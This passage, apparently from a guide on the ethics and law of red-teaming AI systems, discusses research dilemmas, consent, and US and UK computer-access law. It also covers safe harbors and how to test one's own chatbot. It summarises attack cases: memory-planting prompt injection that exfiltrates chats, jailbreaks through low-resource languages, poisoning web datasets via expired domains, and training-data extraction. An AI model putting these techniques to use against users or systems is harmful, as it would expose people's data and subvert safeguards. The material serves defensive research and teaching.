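The department has since archived the report without replacing it, according to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, though USENIX still recommends it as a starting point. The report's age matters less than the fact that it doesn't rank its principles. A team therefore needs other guidance when beneficence favours a study but respect for persons forbids it.

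### Judging by consequences and judging by duties

Kohno and colleagues, a team of two security researchers and a philosopher, study such conflicts by inventing dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which someone must choose whether to divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. They judge each dilemma both as a consequentialist and as a deontologist would. A consequentialist compares outcomes and picks the one that leaves people best off overall. A deontologist asks what duties the researchers in the dilemma have and which rights of other people they must respect. The dilemmas offer only two choices and remove nearly all uncertainty, so that the two approaches give clear and opposite answers.

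In one case, many people suspect that a company's AI system for matching applicants with jobs is biased by race and gender, and some think that attackers could manipulate it. Thieves steal the model and every past application and post everything online. The applicants ask for all copies to be deleted, and the public copies disappear, but a research group still has one. The group could use it to measure any bias, count the people harmed, test the model against attacks and propose remedies. The group would have to keep the applicants' data even after publishing, in case the company disputed the results.

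On the consequentialist analysis, the group should study the data. The theft has already harmed the applicants, and the group won't publish anything that identifies them. About a hundred times as many people will use the system in future, and the study would give them a better chance of getting jobs they are qualified for. Some applicants would be unhappy about the study, but far more people would gain from it. Kohno and colleagues simplify the comparison by assuming that anyone who loses a place once the bias is removed will find another job they want.

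On a deontological analysis, the study is wrong. The applicants' right to privacy doesn't lapse because a thief violated it, and they have said what they want. Using their data to help other people treats them merely as a means, which Kant ruled out. On this view, future applicants' right to fair treatment doesn't permit the group to violate somebody else's rights. The group can't even write to the applicants to ask for consent, because it would have to take their addresses from the stolen files.

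Both analyses apply a moral theory more strictly than most people would. The consequentialist analysis covers only this act, not what would happen if researchers routinely did the same. Thieves who knew that universities would study whatever they leaked could claim to be serving the public, and every copy that researchers kept could also be stolen. The deontological analysis treats privacy as absolute, although many deontologists think a weightier duty can override a lighter one. I suspect most security researchers would want to know how sensitive the applications were before answering.

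A real group would also have more than two choices. It could send the company invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and see which ones the tool forwards to employers. That would reveal bias without using the stolen files. However, it couldn't show how many people the tool had already rejected, and it would waste some employers' time. A regulator might be able to demand the records that the group can't ethically use.

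The method helps a committee see whether its members disagree about the facts or about what matters. Evidence that the study would help many people might change the mind of a member who doubts its benefit, but not of one who thinks nobody may use stolen medical or employment records whatever the benefit. The team can be more confident when both approaches give the same answer. When they differ, the team may be tempted to decide first and then pick the theory that agrees, which Kohno and colleagues explicitly warn against. The method doesn't settle which answer is right, and Kohno and colleagues don't claim that it does. It also doesn't supply missing probabilities, such as how likely an attacker is to find the same flaw.

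### Designs that do less harm

A team can avoid many dilemmas by changing the experiment. USENIX expects researchers who test live services to consider other methods, even if they are harder, and to scale their experiments down.

Researchers can study whether models memorise private data by planting invented secrets in the training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) planted sentences containing random numbers and measured how strongly the trained model favoured each planted number over the other possible numbers. They called this measure exposure and defined it as the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible secrets minus the base-2 logarithm of the planted secret's rank. With a billion possible nine-digit numbers, a planted number that the model ranks first has an exposure of about 30, and one that it ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1. Planting invented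 secrets harms nobody's privacy, and the researchers know exactly what they planted and how often. But a random number isn't much like a patient's message, so a model might memorise one and not the other.

Testing an attack on a local copy of a model protects the people who depend on a live service. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) attacked GPT-2, an OpenAI model that anyone could download, and recovered hundreds of memorised passages. Using a copy avoided disrupting the service for other users, but it did not protect the real people whose names and contact details appeared in some of the passages. A local copy also lacks the filters that a company puts around its commercial model, so an attack that succeeds on the copy may fail on the product.

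Researchers can test prompt injection attacks on themselves. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory that made it send the user's later conversations to an outside server. He used his own conversations for the test. A demonstration like this shows that the attack works, but not how many ordinary users would have noticed something wrong.

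Researchers can show that a poisoning attack is practical without poisoning any data. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noticed that a few of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and replace the images. The researchers bought some and counted the requests from people downloading the datasets, but served no poisoned images. This was enough to show that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a major dataset for $60.

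Some questions require a live system. Lent and colleagues describe a study that scanned Ukrainian infrastructure during the war to see how the fighting affected it. An accident could have cut off civilians who were already in danger, so the researchers took care not to interrupt traffic. They also let people opt out, protected the sensitive data they found and worked with a non-governmental organisation to inform the Ukrainian authorities before publishing.

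### Consent and the choice of test subjects

Consent is valid only if people are told about the study, understand it and agree freely. Dittrich and colleagues add that consent to one use of data doesn't extend to another, and that one member of a group can't consent for the rest. A hospital patient who ticked a box about service improvement, for example, hasn't agreed to let a university attack a model trained on her messages.

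American ethics boards can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the researchers inform people afterwards where appropriate. Attacks on models often meet the impracticability condition, since nobody can contact everyone whose writing is in a training set. The minimal-risk condition is harder to meet if the attack recovers medical details.

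Researchers can also overlook people whose consent they need. In one study, a team deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux kernel to see whether the volunteers who maintain it would notice. Sri Ramulu and colleagues recount that the researchers didn't realise they were experimenting on people, and that their university's review board, when they eventually asked it, also decided that the study had no human subjects. The researchers later withdrew the paper. Anyone who plants a prompt injection in a public software project to see whether the maintainers' AI assistant obeys it would make the same mistake. USENIX tells authors that a board's approval doesn't replace their own analysis.

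Consent becomes more complicated when a flaw concerns a whole language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who could try several of these languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with about 1% in English. Security practice favours doing such a study quietly and telling the developer first, but many linguists who work with small language communities think outsiders should involve the speakers from the start, because researchers have often taken recordings and texts and given little back. Lent and colleagues worry that security research on language models will overlook these norms.

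Zulu speakers have a stake in how the developer responds to the jailbreak, because it could refuse all requests in Zulu or collect Zulu text that its writers never offered. But a public consultation before the fix would publicise the weakness, and no organisation can consent on behalf of every speaker. A reasonable compromise is to bring in a few speakers or a language body under the embargo, and give them a say in what data the team collects and what remedy it recommends. They shouldn't be able to veto a private report to the developer, because the jailbreak could also hurt many people who don't speak the language.

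Researchers who test physical attacks on people must decide whose face or body to use. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) reviewed attacks on computer vision that involved human subjects in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*. They found that many papers described their attacks as "real world" even though the physical testing was minimal, came with few details about the subjects and was often an afterthought. In a well-known example, *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016), three of the researchers wore printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition.

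Testing an attack on colleagues makes informed consent easier to obtain than it would be with strangers, and avoids storing strangers' faces. But a test on three people can't show whom the attack works on. Even if it succeeds for all three, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 37%, and it could be lower still for people who have darker skin or wear a headscarf. Albert and colleagues regard unrepresentative testing as both a scientific fault and a risk to health and safety. A defence that a company tests on the same few faces may protect some customers from impersonation and leave others exposed. Researchers who can't recruit a wider group should at least say whom they tested and avoid claiming that the attack works on people in general.

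### Attacks that protect people

The attackers discussed so far have been researchers or criminals, but someone who wears those spectacle frames to a demonstration may want only to avoid arrest. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, argue that security researchers overlook such people when they call everyone who interferes with a system an attacker. A face-recognition system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other.

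Other attacks can serve the public too. A person who tests whether a particular photograph was in a model's training data might get the evidence she needs to sue the company that used it. Extracting a lender's model may be the only way to find out whether it rejects applicants because of their race. People subject to these systems often have no better option. People who wanted to opt out of Clearview AI, which collected images of faces from the internet, had to send the company a picture of their government identification.

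Albert and colleagues describe an arms race between protesters and the state. Protesters cover their faces, so the state adopts software that recognises partly hidden faces. They switch to patterned clothing, and the state adopts a toolkit that helps defend against it. When they try printed glasses, the state identifies them by their irises or the way they walk instead of their faces, so the contest ends in more intrusive surveillance. Albert and colleagues want companies to follow the UN's principles on business and human rights, turn away abusive clients and refuse to strengthen systems against people whose rights are at risk.

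The best argument for publishing a defence that a dictator might use is that it also protects people at least as vulnerable as the dictator's targets. If attackers can't tell whose records trained a hospital's model, they can't use it to learn that a patient has a rare disease. A face check that masks can't fool would have stopped criminals from claiming unemployment benefits in other people's names. Researchers who withhold such defences leave these people exposed, and the dictator may develop the defences anyway. Evasion is also a poor substitute for rights. It helps only people who know about it and can get glasses that fool face recognition, and the cameras stay in place for everyone else. A ban on police face recognition, which several American cities had adopted by 2020, protects both groups.

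This reply is persuasive in a democracy but much weaker where nobody can vote for a ban. It also doesn't refute most of the recommendations, which concern whom a company works for rather than which techniques researchers may publish. A company that strengthens a particular police force's cameras knows its client and can refuse the work. An academic who publishes a general defence usually can't choose who uses it, so she has a lighter duty, which is to include protesters and auditors when she lists the people it affects. Albert and colleagues also recommend that tools log attacks automatically, but this could backfire, because someone could use the log to identify people who tried to hide.

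Artists face a similar problem with image generators. Glaze, which a team at the University of Chicago released in 2023, makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong style. The model might process an oil portrait as an abstract painting, though a person would see hardly any change to the picture. Nightshade, from the same team, goes further and poisons the model. In tests, fewer than 100 altered images corrupted a leading image generator's output for a particular word, so that a request for a dog might return a cat.

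Glaze is easy to justify because it only limits what a developer can take from the artist's own work. Nightshade is harder to justify because it can affect people who did nothing to the artist, such as users who ask a poisoned model for a picture of a dog. Its makers intend it to raise the cost of training on pictures without permission, and a developer that respects artists' refusals is unlikely to collect many poisoned ones. This argument is plausible for an artist who alters her own pictures on her own site, especially if she discloses it. It wouldn't justify uploading thousands of poisoned images to a collection that others offered freely for training.

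These tools have not held up well against determined opponents. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) found that simple methods, such as adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with an off-the-shelf model, got past Glaze and similar tools. In 2025 LightShed's developers reported that it could detect pictures altered by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and strip out the protection. Protection against face recognition has the same weakness. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2022) points out that people alter a photograph once, before they post it, while the company that collects it can wait for a better model. The Chicago team's updates to Glaze likewise don't protect pictures that other people have already copied.

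For an artist in 2026, Glaze and Nightshade may still be worth using against developers who collect pictures in bulk without cleaning them, but they aren't a good reason to post work she would otherwise keep offline. The people who broke these protections had good reason to publish, since artists were relying on the tools, and the Chicago team itself warns that Glaze isn't a permanent solution. A similar warning is more urgent for tools that hide faces, because a protester who trusts one that no longer works could go to prison.

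## Getting permission to test someone else's system

A study that passes an ethics analysis can still get the tester banned, sued or, at worst, prosecuted. ACM's principle 2.8 asks for a reasonable belief that the owner would authorise the access, but a company that has just caught someone attacking its chatbot will want something firmer. An outside tester can work out where she stands in five steps:

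1. Find out who owns each part of the system. The company whose name is on a chatbot may rent the model from one firm and keep its customers' records with another.
2. Read the terms of use of every service the test will touch, looking for bans on reverse engineering, automated queries and attempts to get past safeguards.
3. Look for a programme that authorises testing, such as a bug bounty or a vulnerability disclosure policy, and check that it includes this system and this kind of flaw.
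4. Work out which laws apply. The tester, the company and the servers may be in three different countries.
5. Save dated copies of the terms and of any permission, then log every account, prompt and result.

Identifying the system's owner comes first because permission from the wrong company doesn't authorize the test. The log is easy to neglect, but most of the protections described below depend on whether the tester acted in good faith, which other people will judge afterwards. If she stopped as soon as she saw a stranger's record, the log can show that. It should note that the record appeared but leave out its contents.

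Testers who look for a programme often find nothing useful. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 44% of vendors had policies that didn't mention AI, and that another 39% either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them. Programmes may also forbid automated testing, which testers almost always use to measure how often a jailbreak works, because doing so can take hundreds of tries. In pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), 131 of 590 programmes on the bug bounty platform HackerOne banned automated testing and two explicitly allowed it. The audit comes from the developers of an automated testing tool, who sorted the policies by keyword, so the counts are rough.

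If no programme covers the test, the tester can write to the owner and ask for permission. If the owner refuses or never answers, she may be able to study an open-weight model instead. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers like Meta's Llama models partly because they can't lose an account for attacking a downloaded copy.

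### How US computer-access law applies to each attack

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Two provisions matter most here. One forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. The other forbids intentionally damaging a computer by knowingly sending code or commands, and "damage" includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Violating either is a crime, and people who suffer a loss can also sue.

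Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, worked out how these provisions would apply to a legitimate customer of an image-recognition service who attacks it. They assumed typical terms of service, which forbade customers to reverse engineer the service, disrupt it or build databases from its answers. US appeals courts disagreed at the time about what "exceeding authorised access" meant. Four read it broadly, so that a customer could violate the law by using her access for an improper purpose, usually one that broke the terms. Three read it narrowly, so that she violated the law only if she got past a technical barrier to reach information closed to her.

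| Attack | Unauthorised access, narrow view | Unauthorised access, broad view | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | No | No | No |
| Extraction of a model or its training data | No | Possible | No |
| Making a model do a task its owner never intended | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampering with a model as others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Exploiting bugs in the software around a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

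Evasion carries the least legal risk because it only makes the service give a wrong answer. The attacker hasn't passed a barrier, broken the assumed terms or impaired anything. Extraction also leaves the system intact, but a court might decide that reconstructing a model from its answers is reverse engineering. Poisoning corrupts the model itself, so it probably counts as damage even if the attacker logged in legitimately.

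These were scholars' predictions rather than court rulings, and they came before ChatGPT. A jailbreak resembles evasion, since a permitted user types something and gets an answer the owner didn't want. But evasion was safe on the broad view only because the scholars assumed terms that didn't forbid it, and Longpre and colleagues found that the leading AI companies' terms do forbid jailbreaks. Prompt injection is riskier for the tester. If a planted instruction makes an email assistant forward a stranger's messages, the attacker has obtained information from a mailbox he had no access to, which looks like unauthorised access on either view. If the assistant deletes the messages, that looks like damage as well.

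### Van Buren and the prosecutors' policy

The Supreme Court took up the disagreement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to that information whatever his motive. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they obtain information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted a narrow ruling and welcomed it, because they expected that companies unable to rely on their terms of service would build better technical defences.

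For a tester with an ordinary account, this means that an improper purpose alone doesn't make her queries a federal crime. But the Court left open whether only a technical barrier can put information off limits or whether a contract can too. A company could still argue that its terms put the training data off limits, even though anyone with the right prompt can extract it from the model. The ruling also didn't concern the damage provision, so poisoning somebody's live model is as legally risky as it was before. And a company can still sue a customer for breach of contract under state law.

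In May 2022 the Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Good faith means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, taking care to avoid harm, and using the findings mainly to improve security or safety. The department also gave up most cases in which someone merely exceeded what a contract allowed, according to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022). Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any CFAA charge. Legal News (2022) reported that if the section advises against the charge, the prosecutor must inform the Deputy Attorney General before going ahead.

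This policy protects a careful tester from the worst outcome, but it has large gaps. Someone who demands money to keep quiet about a flaw isn't acting in good faith, even if they call themselves a researcher, so the policy doesn't cover them. The policy has no effect on civil lawsuits, as a commentary on JD Supra warned, and it doesn't bind state or foreign prosecutors. A later administration could also withdraw it.

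The definition is a particular problem for AI because it refers to *security* flaws. A researcher who shows that a chatbot will write racist abuse may not have found a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". Her company had asked the department for guidance on AI but had to proceed without it.

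In *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025) judge that the long-standing risks from computer-access law, copyright law and terms of service are now better understood and in some respects considerably smaller. They are more concerned about research that involves deception, which may fall under anti-fraud laws. A tester who opens accounts under false names should therefore get legal advice, even if she never breaks into a system.

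### The copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is copyrighted, so a tester might fear that getting past a chatbot's safeguards would violate the law. Every three years the Librarian of Congress adopts exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. Security research already had one, and in the latest round researchers asked for another to cover studies of AI systems' trustworthiness, including bias.

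The Library of Congress (2024) published its final rule that October without the exemption. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, had recommended against it. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* explains that she attributed the researchers' difficulties to companies' control of their own platforms, not to section 1201, and thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which the Office must consult, had supported an exemption.

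The refusal to grant an exemption helped researchers more than it seemed to. Researchers need an exemption only for something the law forbids, and in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy interprets the rule as confirming that the techniques in question don't violate section 1201. If that is right, a tester who types an adversarial prompt faces little risk under this law. But a company could still argue otherwise in court, so an exemption would have been safer to rely on. The next regular set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

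### The British debate

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence, and it has no defence for people who meant well. A British tester can't rely on the American prosecutors' policy, even if the chatbot she attacks is American.

In December 2025 a UK minister said that the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who spot and share vulnerabilities, as long as they meet certain safeguards, Computer Weekly reported. In February 2026 the opposition proposed a clause that would have made the government review the need for such a defence within a year of a separate cyber security bill becoming law (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). By May the government had put reform of the Computer Misuse Act into its National Security Bill. The Record quoted CyberUp, which campaigns for reform, as calling this a "genuine turning point".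 But Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than the defence researchers had hoped for.

Testers of AI systems have an extra reason to read the final wording of any legal defence, because one written for people who look for *vulnerabilities* might protect someone who gets a chatbot to leak private records but not someone who jailbreaks it. Until a defence is in force, both testers need the system owner's permission.

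### Promises not to sue or ban

A company can remove much of the legal risk by offering a safe harbor, which is a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith under stated rules. Many companies already offered one for conventional security research when Longpre and colleagues proposed extending it to testing for any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks and hateful output. Their proposal covers both legal protection and account access.

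In the legal part, the company promises not to sue or threaten a tester who follows its disclosure policy. It treats her work as authorised under the CFAA, makes no claim under section 1201 and waives any terms of use that would forbid the research. If someone else sues her, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith. In return, she tests only the systems in scope, reports flaws promptly and keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If she finds private data, she stops, reports it and deletes her copies.

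The proposal covers account access because a company can stop research by suspending accounts, without suing anyone. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the proposal, after he showed that its model reproduced copyrighted images. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Much of the other evidence comes from informal conversations among researchers, so it can't show how common suspensions are, and it leaves out anyone too worried to start.

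Under this part of the proposal, a company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testers, offers independent review of research proposals, hears appeals and restores accounts it suspended by mistake. It also agrees not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company shouldn't be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed, because it could withdraw protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. OpenAI read a draft before the proposal was published and, in response, extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety.

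HackerOne (2026) turned the legal part into a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, launched on 20 January. An adopter recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, refrains from legal action, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. This support may not cover a tester's legal fees. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, an adopter shouldn't decide alone whether somebody acted in good faith and can't withdraw the protection retroactively. But HackerOne's summary of adopters' promises doesn't include keeping accounts open, so a tester who is protected from a lawsuit could still lose her access.

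The promise applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. A company can give up its own right to sue, but it can't give up another company's right or authorise access to someone else's computer. The promise doesn't bind prosecutors either, as Longpre and colleagues also point out. In some countries it is illegal to generate certain images for any reason, and only a government can protect a tester from prosecution for that.

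There is little public evidence about which companies have adopted HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic, General Motors and the UK Ministry of Defence as customers but doesn't say whether any of them have adopted it. New programmes include the safe harbor for conventional research by default, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. In May 2026, pwnkit found the conventional version in 171 of 590 programmes and didn't count the AI version. Anthropic's disclosure programme, which has since closed, had the conventional version switched on and the AI field blank, but the bounty programme that replaced it may have different settings. A tester therefore has to look for the AI safe harbor badge on each programme's page.

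### Whether safe harbors shelter bad actors

Critics worry that a safe harbor would let someone who wants instructions for making a nerve agent excuse his requests by claiming to be a red teamer, and would limit what the developer could do to stop him.

Longpre and colleagues handle the legal part well by making protection depend on what a person did, not on what he claims to be, and requiring him to justify his conduct afterwards. Someone who keeps the instructions and reports nothing has broken the rules, so the developer can still sue him and the police can still arrest him. The developer also loses little, because the threat of a lawsuit over terms of use never deterred criminals much. Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that such terms mostly deter researchers, because researchers read them.

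The objection is stronger against the account-access part. Suspending an account does stop a criminal, even one who has never read the terms. But the developer has to decide before anyone can know what the user will do with the answers, and a criminal's prompts may be identical to a researcher's. Longpre and colleagues admit that telling the two apart is the main difficulty and suggest two ways around it. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of their access. Alternatively, the developer could suspend suspicious accounts as usual but give researchers a fair and transparent way to appeal.

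Requiring approval before testing and letting banned testers appeal both have drawbacks. Advance approval favours people at well-known institutions over, say, a nurse who notices something odd, and an appeal does little for a student whose account is restored after her deadline. It seems reasonable to require approval for tests that could produce instructions for a weapon, where one wrong decision might kill people, and to rely on appeals for the rest. If a developer bans first and reviews the ban quickly, someone seeking help with a nerve agent gains hardly any extra time.

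### A chatbot built on another company's model

Suppose an airline runs a customer-service chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. The chatbot looks up bookings in a database run by a third company. The airline has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor and put the chatbot in scope. The developer has its own bounty programme, but the database company has neither a safe harbor nor a bounty programme.

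| What the tester wants to do | What the airline's permission covers | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Plant an instruction in her own booking and see whether the chatbot obeys it | The chatbot's behaviour | Any attack on the database company's software |
| Jailbreak the chatbot so that it writes abuse | The airline's own claims against her | The developer's usage policy |
| Try the same jailbreak in the developer's own app | Nothing | The whole test, which needs the developer's permission |
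| Read a stranger's booking | Nothing she should rely on | The stranger's privacy rights |

The planted instruction is the easiest test to justify. She can open two accounts of her own and see whether the chatbot shows one the other's booking, so no stranger's data is at risk. She should still ask the airline whether the test could affect the database, because programmes often exclude connected services, as Protect AI's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* expressly does.

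The jailbreak is a harder case, even though the airline has agreed to it. The abusive requests reach the developer through the airline's account, so the developer may suspend the airline and leave its passengers without a chatbot. It may also ban the tester's personal account if it learns who she is. The airline should clear the test with the developer first, or check that its contract allows testing. The tester can ask the airline not to pass on her name. GitHub similarly promises in its safe harbor to share a tester's identity with third parties only if she agrees in writing.

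If the jailbreak works, she will want to know whether the weakness is in the airline's set-up or in the model, since a weak model could affect every other company that uses it. Testing it in the developer's app would help her find out, but she should do so only if the developer's programme accepts this kind of flaw. OpenAI (2026) opened a programme in March for abuse and safety problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic is looking for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, so a trick that only produces insults about delayed flights might not qualify. If neither kind of programme is available, she can give the airline her results and let it ask the developer.

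If an airline withdraws its safe harbor while a researcher is still testing its system, the tests she has already run should still be covered, as long as she can show when she ran them and what the airline's policy page promised that day. She needs new permission for any further tests.

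## Testing one's own system before and after release

A developer doesn't need anyone's permission to attack its own model. The harder question is how much testing is enough, and ACM's call for "extraordinary care" doesn't give an amount. A developer or deployer can work it out in six steps:

1. State which attackers the system has to withstand.
2. Choose tests that match those attackers.
3. Include attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it.
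4. Set a pass mark before seeing any results.
5. Record what nobody tested.
6. Test again after every change, including every fix.

A team is negligent at one of these steps if it does less than a careful team with the same resources would. By that standard, a charity can test less than a large AI company, but it can't skip a step. Courts have their own tests of negligence, which vary by country.

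### Choosing attackers and tests

Suppose the hospital is about to release its triage chatbot. The likely attackers include a patient who wants to jump the queue, a thief looking for medical records and an employee with a grudge. The patient can only type into the chatbot, while the employee may be able to change the documents it reads. For each attacker, the hospital should write down the attacker's goal, what they can access and how many attempts they could make.

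OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes attackers in this way. It sets out three cyberattack scenarios, including a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking, and considers which skills and resources existing groups lack. OpenAI decided to concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each would make slow progress. This reasoning doesn't suit the hospital, where one wrong answer about a dose could kill someone. A hospital is negligent if it copies a developer's list of attackers without checking that it fits, or if it leaves out the employee because testing for insiders is awkward.

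The tests should then resemble what those attackers would do. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared attacks that used a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. Against GPT-5.4, 2.74% of the single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 24.68% of the conversational ones. Some other models resisted conversational attacks better, and for one the success rate was almost 35 percentage points lower than for single messages. A team therefore can't estimate one rate from the other. It is careless to test only single messages because they are cheaper if patients will have long conversations with the chatbot, or to test only in English if the hospital's patients speak Zulu.

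Adaptive attackers study a defence and change their attack until it works. Testing against a fixed list of known attacks is a poor substitute, because developers can train a model to resist everything on the list. GPT-5.6 Sol got a perfect score on OpenAI's test of known prompt injections that arrive through connectors, which link a model to services such as email, so OpenAI can't use that test to find further weaknesses. In August it added results from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to keep inventing new attacks.

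OpenAI also had four private red-teaming organisations attack the safeguards for over a month before launch. Unlike a criminal, they could see how its classifiers labelled each attempt. In earlier biosecurity tests, OpenAI switched off some protections so that outside testers could probe the others separately. This extra access partly makes up for testers having only weeks, when criminals have years. The hospital can't afford four firms, but it can describe its filters to one skilled outsider and give her a few days to get past them. Relying on a defence that has faced only older attacks is negligent. The research team that circumvented 13 published defences did so by adapting its attack to each one.

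### Pass marks, records and retests

Bad results are harder to explain away if a team sets its pass mark before testing. A hospital might decide, for example, that its chatbot fails if it reveals one patient's record to another even once in 3,000 attempts, but passes if a few attempts to jump the queue succeed, because those do less harm.

Any model is likely to have some jailbreak, so a pass mark of zero successful jailbreaks is probably unattainable. OpenAI aims instead to make finding a universal jailbreak take "considerable time and effort". On its own, that phrase would be a bad pass mark, because managers who wanted to launch could decide after testing what counted as considerable. A specific number of hours of expert work would be better. If testing shows that the mark was too lenient or too strict, the team can raise it freely but should lower it only with written agreement from someone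 who doesn't depend on the launch.

The record of what the developer did not test might list other languages, images, long conversations, attacks by staff and any tool the chatbot can use. This record matters most to people who buy or use the system. A hospital that reads "we found no jailbreaks" may assume that the developer tested everything, when it tested only English text. A developer that calls a model secure on the basis of such limited tests misleads its customers.

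Retesting has to cover more than the part that changed. When SpaceXAI replaced its Grok 4.3 model with Grok 4.5, testers found that an expert's biological jailbreaks had stopped working, but those for chemical, nuclear, explosive and cyber requests were at least as numerous as before. Changing a setting can also affect security. Cisco found that turning on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before answering, cut the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by about 45 percentage points. A deployer who turned it off to save money could lose that protection without noticing.

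After a fix, the team should try variations of the attack as well as the original. OpenAI's best automated jailbreak succeeded on 10% of cyber tasks early in its testing of GPT-5.6 and on none after further work, but that result covers only one attack. Outsiders can't always check a fix. The Decoder reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours and then couldn't verify the final repair. Developers also need to test whether ordinary requests still work. For example, a fix that blocked one jailbreak by making the chatbot refuse to discuss drug doses would stop it from helping many patients.

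Some changes happen without the deployer's knowledge. OpenAI published new assessments of capabilities and safeguards when it updated GPT-5.6 in August 2026, but a developer's assessment doesn't cover the hospital's own documents and settings. The hospital should require advance notice of model changes in its contract and rerun its tests each time.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose the hospital attacks its chatbot 300 times and never succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − *p*)^300, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but it can't rule out a rate just under that. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound at about 3/*n* after *n* attempts with no successes.

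If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once.

| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible success rate | Chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

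To put an upper bound of 5% on the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once, the hospital needs about 58 test attempts, all unsuccessful, for every attempt it expects the attacker to make. The true success rate per attempt may be much lower than the upper bound the tests support, or even zero, but the hospital doesn't know that.

The attempts also may not be independent. If the hospital ran 30 prompts ten times each, and each prompt either always works or never does, the repeats add no information and the bound is nearly 10%. An automated grader can also miss successes. One missed 23.6% of them in a comparison of models described below, and that miss rate would raise the bound from 1% to 1.3%.

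Even these corrections depend on real attackers choosing their attempts the way the testers did. A success rate of 1% could mean that every kind of attack works once in 100 tries, or that one kind in 100 works every time. The average is the same, but in the second case an attacker who finds the right kind can succeed every time and share it with others. Attackers also drop what the system blocks and refine what nearly worked, so their later tries are more likely to succeed than their first. For an attacker like this, 63% could seriously underestimate the chance of success, and repeating the old attacks another thousand times wouldn't correct it.

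### A comparison of four models

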